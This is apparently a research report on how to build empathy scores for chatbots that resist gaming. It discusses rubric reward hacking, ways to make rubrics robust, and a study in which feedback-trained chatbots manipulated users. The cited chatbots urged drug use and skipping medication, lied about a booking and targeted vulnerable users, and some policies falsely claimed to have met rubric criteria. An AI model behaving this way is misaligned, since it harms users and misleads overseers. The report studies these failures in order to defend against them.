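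These results look inconsistent with those of Liu and colleagues, whose participants found people more empathetic than chatbots, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Wenger and colleagues asked whether "the response was empathetic", which a person can accept without believing that the responder feels anything. Their human writers had instructions to be empathetic and wrote one reply, while Liu's were strangers discussing a news story. People may judge the sympathy of a message differently from that of a conversation partner.

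The objection is therefore partly right. Recipients, as well as detached readers, often like what chatbots write, and a score that marked every such reply low would not reflect their preferences. But none of these studies compared a stock reply with a specific one by the same writer, so people may like AI replies because of the stock phrases or because of the paraphrasing and advice around them.

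### Warmth and accuracy

A reply can also feel kind and be wrong. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a chatbot warmer affects its accuracy. They published the study in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, with another model added to some of the control tests.

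The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with expressions of empathy, validating language and a more informal tone, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they used an automated score that compares a text's probability after phrases such as "My friend said" with its probability after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the new replies seemed warmer.

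The models then answered factual questions, with and without an added personal remark. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

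The dangerous case for the daughter would combine the two. Suppose she writes, "I'm exhausted and I forgot Dad's evening pill. I think I should give him two in the morning." Doubling up after a missed dose is a mistake for many medicines. The reply "You're doing your best, and that sounds like a sensible plan" would probably score well on warmth but could harm her father. A reply that told her to check the leaflet or call a pharmacist first might seem less supportive.

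Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but after adjusting for length the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

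The most informative check used the same conversations to train models in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Changes in their error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

The experiment changed a whole style, including validation and informality, so it can't show what stock phrases do on their own. A model can say "I'm sorry you're so tired" without agreeing about the pills. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement often occur together in the human writing that models learn from, and that examples of warm but honest disagreement might help separate them. Shi and colleagues object to blaming empathy itself. Both positions allow for a chatbot that is kind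 and correct. The results are still a warning to anyone who relies on an empathy score alone, because warmth scores rose while the answers got worse, and the change barely showed up on standard tests.

The size of the problem in current products is uncertain. The models date from 2024, and companies may train their products more carefully. Users may also rarely combine a sad remark, a factual question and a wrong guess in one message. But the training data came from general conversations, and a companion chatbot trained on more emotional ones might be affected more.

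### The missing experiment

No study described here varies only stock phrases and then measures how users fare later or what they decide. The closest studies change something broader or collect only ratings.

*Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) describes an experiment that switched a health chatbot's empathetic wording on and off. Forty-eight people in China each used several versions and rated their trust, satisfaction and dependency. They acted out hypothetical health problems to protect their privacy, so the experiment couldn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

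The exercise-coaching study by Li and colleagues measured behaviour, but it varied the overall amount of empathy rather than stock phrases alone. In its pilot, the empathetic version expressed empathy in every message and usually wrote more, which may be why participants found it slightly less natural. Because length and empathy changed together, the pilot couldn't isolate the effect of any particular phrase.

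Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Such a trial is an even broader test because it evaluates the whole program. The program's exercises and advice could produce the benefit even if its sympathetic phrases did nothing.

Some evidence about decisions exists, but it concerns chatbots agreeing with users. Quartz reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models sided with users 49% more often than people did. A single agreeable answer left people more certain that they were right and less willing to admit their own part in a conflict. If a chatbot told the daughter that she had done nothing wrong, she might feel better and be less likely to apologise to her father. "I understand how you feel" contains no such judgment, so it may not have the same effect.

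A direct test would give two groups of users the same advice, adding stock phrases for one group and neutral sentences of the same length for the other. Weeks later, researchers would compare the groups' wellbeing and what they had done about their problems. The test would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Zhan and colleagues explain that even a smaller live study of their own system would be difficult because participants would have to tell a chatbot about painful experiences, so researchers would first need safeguards such as access to human support and a way to stop at any time.

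## Building and testing a score that is harder to inflate

Until someone runs that experiment, developers will keep tuning chatbots with automated scores, so it matters how easily a model can inflate them. Several methods make inflation harder, but each has drawbacks and no known method prevents it entirely. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from medical and science questions rather than emotional support.

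### Relevance before empathy

If a judge gives a reply 0.9 for empathy and 0.1 for relevance, the average is 0.5, even though the reply has almost nothing to do with the user's message. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09, so high empathy can't make up for low relevance, just as good reasoning couldn't make up for a wrong verdict from Echo-N1's judge. The Empathy-Concern Index also multiplies its factors, but none of them measures relevance.

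A plain product is unfair to practical advice, though. The tip about the pharmacist's tablet box might get 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for empathy, and its product is 0.09 too. It makes more sense to multiply only by a quality that every good reply needs, and to add qualities that can reasonably stand in for each other:

score = relevance × (empathy + help) / 2

With 0.9 for help, the tip now scores 0.45. The irrelevant reply, with nothing for help, scores 0.045.

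Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, used a similar mixture to train a model that responds to people in distress, using images as well as text. Five scores rate how well the model reads the image, recognises the emotion, understands the situation, chooses a way to support the person, and writes the reply. The reward is

reward = average of the three understanding scores × strategy score × reply score.

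A model that understands the person well (0.9 on average) but chooses a poor strategy and writes a poor reply (0.25 each) would average 0.64 across the five scores, but its reward under this formula is 0.06. Ren and colleagues didn't multiply all five scores because that would make training too sensitive to noise. If a judge wrongly gives a zero 5% of the time on each score, independently, 23% of good replies would get a reward of zero if five scores were multiplied, compared with 10% if two were.

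People preferred the finished system to an earlier one in 75.3% of 450 comparisons, but the finished system had several new features besides the multiplication. When Ren and colleagues removed only the multiplication, most of the automatic measures got slightly worse. For example, the average gap between the empathy levels of the system's replies and those of human replies rose from 0.36 to 0.41. These results modestly support multiplying, but no person rated the version without it.

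The harder problem is how to measure relevance. Similarity to the user's message rewards an echo, as Zhang and Ive's GPT-2 model showed, and a check on the topic lets through "I understand how you feel". One possible remedy is to ask whether the reply would fit other people's messages equally well:

specific relevance = fit with this message − average fit with other users' messages

A stock phrase that fits the daughter's message at 0.8 and other distressed users' messages at 0.8 scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The specific reply might score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A reply that echoes her message would still score well because it repeats her details, so the score for help has to account for that. A serious flaw is that the measure would also penalize advice to call an emergency number, which fits many people in danger but may be the most important sentence in the conversation. A developer would need to exempt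 such advice.

A judge can also be required to quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, found that a model increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the explanation it was supposed to give was missing. The researchers flagged answers containing such claims and had another language model regrade them, quoting the text that supported each criterion. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, before any program had checked the quotations. An empathetic chatbot might make a similar claim, such as "I've listened carefully to everything you've told me". That sentence should earn nothing if the judge has to quote both the words that show understanding and the user's words they respond to.

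### Criteria that must hold together

Multiplication also works inside a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum causes much of what goes wrong in rubric training, because a model that misses the one important decision can make up the points by meeting easy, minor criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it on coverage, the usual rubric score, and on appropriateness, which uses physician-written criteria that were not used in training.

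| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum of the criteria wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, while the model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

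When criteria are grouped so that a response must meet all of them to earn the group's weight, the policy gains more by improving on the criteria it meets least often. Suppose a group has three criteria: acknowledge the daughter's distress, mention the two arguments, and address the doses. The policy meets them independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Raising the first probability by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 of the group's weight to the expected reward. Raising the last by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, which is 4.5 times as much. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, both improvements would increase the expected reward equally.

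Giving credit only when all three criteria hold makes reward rare. They all hold in only 3.6% of replies here, so if the policy writes eight replies to a message, there is a 75% chance that none earns the credit and the policy learns nothing from these criteria. Grouping more criteria together makes this worse.

The results also leave some doubt about this particular method. The trained model's appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's. Regrouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which supports the argument about sums. But asking the judge for one overall grade on the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%, about the same as ProRubric's 38%. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to what rubrics leave out. That explanation and the one about sums can both be true, since the untrained model kept its lead even after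 the grouping changed.

### An instrument that chooses its own criteria

Someone still has to decide which criteria go into the score. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, automated part of that decision for chatbots that offer emotional support. They wrote nine criteria by hand, removed two that largely duplicated others, and then had a language model propose additions and removals. A program kept a change only if it raised

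fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × non-redundancy.

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination is how well the criteria separate models, reliability is how stable the scores are when a judge repeats the scoring, and transfer is how well the results carry over to new kinds of conversation. The process stopped automatically at eleven criteria, after four rounds without improvement. Multiplying the factors prevented some bad trade-offs. In six rounds, for example, the program kept a criterion that separated models well, even though dropping it would have made the set less redundant.

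Huang and colleagues call this an "anti-gaming" measure. It guards against gaming the choice of criteria, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from gaming the finished score. Word count, for example, could do well on all four factors without measuring anything a distressed person needs. It separates models, gives the same result every time, works on any conversation, and might not duplicate other criteria.

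Their case for using several judges is stronger. When one judge scored the same conversations twice, the noise in the scores was 0.095. Between judges from different model families it was 1.439, about fifteen times as much, and the two kinds of noise were almost unrelated. Averaging ten runs of one judge would therefore remove only the smaller kind. Using judges from several companies also makes it harder for a policy to raise its score by exploiting one model's preferences, although models trained on similar text may share some of them.

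Rewriting a rubric around countable features removed 85% of the disagreement between strong judges but hardly helped a weak judge. The improvement is useful, but it is a little worrying because countable features are often the easiest to add to a response without helping anyone.

The clearest benefit came from keeping the criteria separate. The advice restraint criterion measures whether a chatbot holds back from giving advice when the user wants to be heard. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, it fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of the nine original criteria fell by only 0.32. A drop of 2.44 in one criterion lowers an equal-weighted average of nine by just 0.27, so a company that compared only the averages could easily have missed the change. An instruction to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice raised GPT-5's advice restraint score by 3.46 points,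 though independent judges measured a gain a little under half that size. The later GPT-5.4 recovered 1.71 points without the instruction.

Huang and colleagues validated the instrument mainly by checking that different judges ranked models similarly and that the instrument reproduced a known order of capability. They used human ratings little because, they argue, people disagree too much about subjective conversations to serve as a standard. They put the ceiling on the correlation between raters at about 0.45.

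Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing. On real conversations between people, the main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other models, but the panel's scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. On a measure better suited to the many tied ratings, that correlation was 0.15. Huang and colleagues report both figures and say that the instrument still needs a human study. Low agreement between people limits how well any score can match their ratings, but agreement between language models still can't substitute for agreement with people.

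### Counting faults

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave most of their weight to things a reply should contain. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) has 809 measures, each describing either a beneficial behaviour a chatbot should show or a harmful one it should avoid, and reports scores for the two kinds separately. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation designed to test one measure, and a model judge decides whether the behaviour occurred.

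Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable one in only 53.1%. In another version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points on desirable behaviour and 38.6 points on avoiding harm, so a buyer who looked only at desirable behaviour would have missed most of the difference between them.

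The two percentages come from different measures and scenarios, so they don't establish that avoiding harm is harder in general. The simulated users were also meant to pressure the models. The models often did well at emotional support and did worst at helping users learn for themselves, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is good but means it disagreed in about one case in six.

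Faults in a reply to the daughter might include claiming to have cared for a sick parent, approving a double dose, or telling her that every family goes through this. If a rubric gives half its weight to avoiding faults, an empty reply earns 0.5 because it commits none. Subtracting points for each fault avoids this, but a policy can win the points back by adding more good features. A failure clause cancels the credit, so a warm reply that approves the double dose gets nothing for its warmth.

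When a fault cancels credit, a judge's mistakes distort the score more. Some faults are hard for judges to detect, such as the dismissive replies in the study by Kumar and colleagues, and penalizing those harshly would mostly add noise. It seems sensible to cancel credit only for faults that a judge can identify reliably, such as unsafe medical advice, and to have people check a sample for the subtler ones.

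### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric gives a policy hundreds of training steps to find its easiest points. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make it less predictable by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step. If *m* is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

reward = [sum of *m* × *w* for criteria that hold] / [sum of *m* × *w* for all criteria],

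where *w* is the criterion's weight. At least three criteria always remain. All sixteen answers to the same question face the same reduced rubric, because otherwise one answer could beat another just by drawing easier criteria. The judge grades every criterion in one call anyway, so the method adds no judging cost.

The researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, then tested the models on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, including both the highest scores and the averages over the last third of training.

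| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score. It mainly slowed the decline afterwards, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain much less from it. Even with dropout, the decline in science remained large. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse score late in training (27.7) than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. All these figures come from single training runs.

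Rubrics often contain the same requirement twice in different words. If each copy is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, so the policy is usually still rewarded for that requirement. A variant called block dropout therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together. It raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers instead lowered the late medical score to 27.0.

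The earlier rubric for the daughter shows a limit of using dropout against stock phrases. The stock reply met every criterion that the specific reply met, plus one more, so the specific reply can at best tie with it, whichever criteria are dropped. Dropout can discourage a policy from relying on one criterion, but it can't add a requirement missing from the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

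Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair the criteria themselves. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote and alternates between attacking and repairing it. In the attack, a model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails at the task. A separate judge, which doesn't receive the rubric, has to confirm that the defect is real and serious. In the repair, a model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

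One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital. In the daughter's case, an attacker might submit the stock reply, and the repair might be to change "acknowledges the user's distress" to "connects the user's distress to something she described". The stock reply would then fail, and the specific reply would still pass.

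The researchers tested rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubrics scored that one higher. Rubrics written in a single step were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Having the attacker describe possible defects instead of writing a flawed answer gave 71.7%, and writing answers without trying to make them bad gave 72.8%. The improvement seems to depend on having a concrete bad answer. It didn't come from longer checklists, as the average rubric on one set of questions grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

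RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons when the researchers trained three models on the rubrics. None of these tests measured empathy, and some of the margins were small. The strongest model's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 42.4% with RubricArmor, 42.2% with the best alternative and 40.0% before training.

The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. By default, the same language model serves as the attacker, the judge and the repairer. If it rates "You are not alone" as moving in every context, it may never submit the phrase as an attack, or may not classify it as a defect.

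The measured exploitation rate depends heavily on the checker that decides whether an exploit has succeeded. *ImpossibleRubrics* tested 45 generated rubrics against answers written to exploit them, then changed only the checker's set-up. The rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% for the same rubrics, answers and scores. A claim that a rubric is now harder to exploit therefore means little unless the rubric was tested with the same checker and set-up before and after.

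### A measure kept out of training

None of these repairs shows whether a particular training run has gone wrong. To find out, a developer needs a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge for this, grading their dropout experiments every 20 steps. In the medical run without dropout, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then began to fall while the training judge's climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to 44.

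The direction of the two curves is more informative than the size of the gap. A judge that always scores ten points too high shifts its own curve upwards but can't make the other judge's curve fall. This reasoning fails if a judge's bias changes as the replies change. For example, a strong judge that penalizes replies more as they get longer would produce the same pattern, so it helps to read some replies from before and after the curves diverge.

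The main drawback of a held-out score is expense. In these experiments the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks. The score also becomes less independent each time someone uses it to choose between versions. A team that compares forty versions on it and releases the best one has selected partly for the score's errors, and needs a fresh measure for the final decision. For empathy, the best choice is probably a small set of blind ratings by people, ideally those who received the replies.

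A cheaper warning signal is the one that Mahmoud and colleagues calculate from the policy's own probabilities for answers it wrote with the rubric in view. They call it the self-internalization gap:

gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it]

The value is normally below zero, because answers written for a rubric are more probable when the rubric is in the prompt. If the policy gives each token (a word or part of a word) a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the value is log 0.40 − log 0.50 = −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the 0.40 might rise to 0.47 and the value to −0.06. A later fall back to −0.15 would be a reason to stop.

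In four training runs, the gap's correlation with the score from a panel of three stronger models was between 0.91 and 0.97. Unlike the exploitation rate, the gap can be calculated without the panel. But the calculation requires the policy's probabilities, so a company that buys a chatbot from someone else usually can't do it.

The signal also missed a relevant failure. With a strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, yet judges who worked without the rubric preferred the original model on the medical questions 78.4% of the time. The gap can reveal that a policy has stopped getting better at what the rubric describes, but it can't reveal that the rubric describes the wrong thing.

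### A test with control replies

Before training anything, a developer can test a score on replies whose ranking by quality is already known. Higgins and Heilman did this with altered answers in their work on essay scoring. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes several kinds of deliberately poor answers, such as fluent but irrelevant ones, plausible but wrong ones, and ones that discuss the method but never give the answer.

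*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the idea to 300 medical cases and found the incentive in the reward before training began. Under the weighted sum, naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore remove the advice, add a technical term and still increase its reward. With ProRubric, naming the item raised the reward by 2.2 points, and deleting the advice lowered it by the same amount.

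The following test for an empathy score illustrates these principles, but nobody has validated it. It starts with a good reply to the daughter, the specific one about the two arguments, and adds five controls. The last column gives each reply's average score per word on the toy word list. The specific reply scores 0.05.

| Control reply | Expected result | What a failure suggests | Toy score |
|---|---|---|---|
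| Stock phrase alone: "I understand how you feel" | Below the specific reply and the plain tip | The score rewards wording that fits anyone | 0.40 |
| The phrase four times | No higher than the phrase once | The score counts repetitions, or rewards length | 0.40 |
| The specific reply followed by "Sorry, understand, feel" | No higher than the specific reply | Keyword insertion works | 0.17 |
| A good reply to another user: "Three nights of listening to her breathing must leave you frightened. Did the vet say when the tablets start working?" | At or near the bottom | The score ignores the user's message | 0.05 |
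| Plain but useful: the tip about the pharmacist's tablet box | Above the stock phrase, and near the specific reply | The score requires emotional words | 0 |

The toy score passes only the repetition test. It ranks the stock phrase highest and the useful tip lowest, and it doesn't distinguish the reply about the cat from the reply about the father.

The formula that multiplies by relevance works better. Suppose a judge gives the specific reply 0.7 for empathy, 0.3 for help and 0.8 for specific relevance, and gives the tip 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Both score 0.40. The stock phrase and the reply about the cat score zero or near it, since neither is more relevant to the daughter than to anyone else. But if the three appended words raise the empathy mark from 0.7 to 0.8, the reply with keywords scores 0.44 and ranks first. Multiplying by relevance doesn't prevent this, because the reply was already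 relevant. The developer would need to fix the empathy judge, perhaps by requiring it to quote its evidence.

The expected order depends on what the score is for. EPITOME would rightly give the tip no points, which is a reason not to use that scale as the only reward for a chatbot that is supposed to help.

The test should run on several hundred messages, with new controls for each, because one message proves little. The average change in score is a useful summary but can hide rare failures. If appended keywords raise the score for 5% of messages, a person comparing two chatbots might reasonably ignore the effect, but a chatbot being trained on the score may learn which kind of message the trick works on and use it every time. The controls also become uninformative once a team has tuned its score to pass them, so someone outside the team should write a separate set. An attacker like RubricArmor's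 could help find new controls.

A score could pass most of the test by marking nearly everything low. The benchmark in *ImpossibleRubrics* includes 48 answerable questions among its impossible ones, which can expose rubrics that reject good answers too. An empathy test also needs good replies in different styles, including short ones and ones that open with a conventional "I'm so sorry".

### Asking the users

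A company could instead ask its users to rate the chatbot. Their feedback costs almost nothing, and it comes from the people the chatbot is supposed to help rather than from an outside judge. But OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o suggests a difficulty with relying on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines how serious the problem can become.

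Researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, a program picked out the conversations with the best and worst feedback, and the chatbot was trained to respond more as it had in the best ones and less as it had in the worst. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

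The chatbot learned to say what earned approval. It told a restaurant chef with a history of overdose that a small amount of heroin before an important evening was a great idea. It said it had booked a table when the booking system had returned an error. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication, the chatbot encouraged it. The daughter's case is similar to the patient's. If she is exhausted and wants permission to ignore the evening pill, she may give a thumbs-up to a reply that grants it.

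Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from the conversation and gave harmful replies only to them. If their satisfaction rose from 0.2 to 0.9, average satisfaction across all users would rise by only 0.014, which would look like a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's safety test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a model as a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

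The users were language models, and the researchers designed the situations to make manipulation possible, so the results don't measure how often it happens in real products. They argue that manipulation can arise even if only a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible, since people often rate a reply before they know how its advice turned out. RLVER's training has a related weakness, because its reward is how a simulated user feels when the conversation ends.

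Feedback is safer to use as a check than as a training reward. A company could ask the daughter a week later whether the pills are sorted out and whether she and her father are on better terms, and keep the answers out of training. Few users would reply, and those who did might not be typical. The company would also need to check results for vulnerable users separately, because the average across all users could improve even if this group were being harmed.
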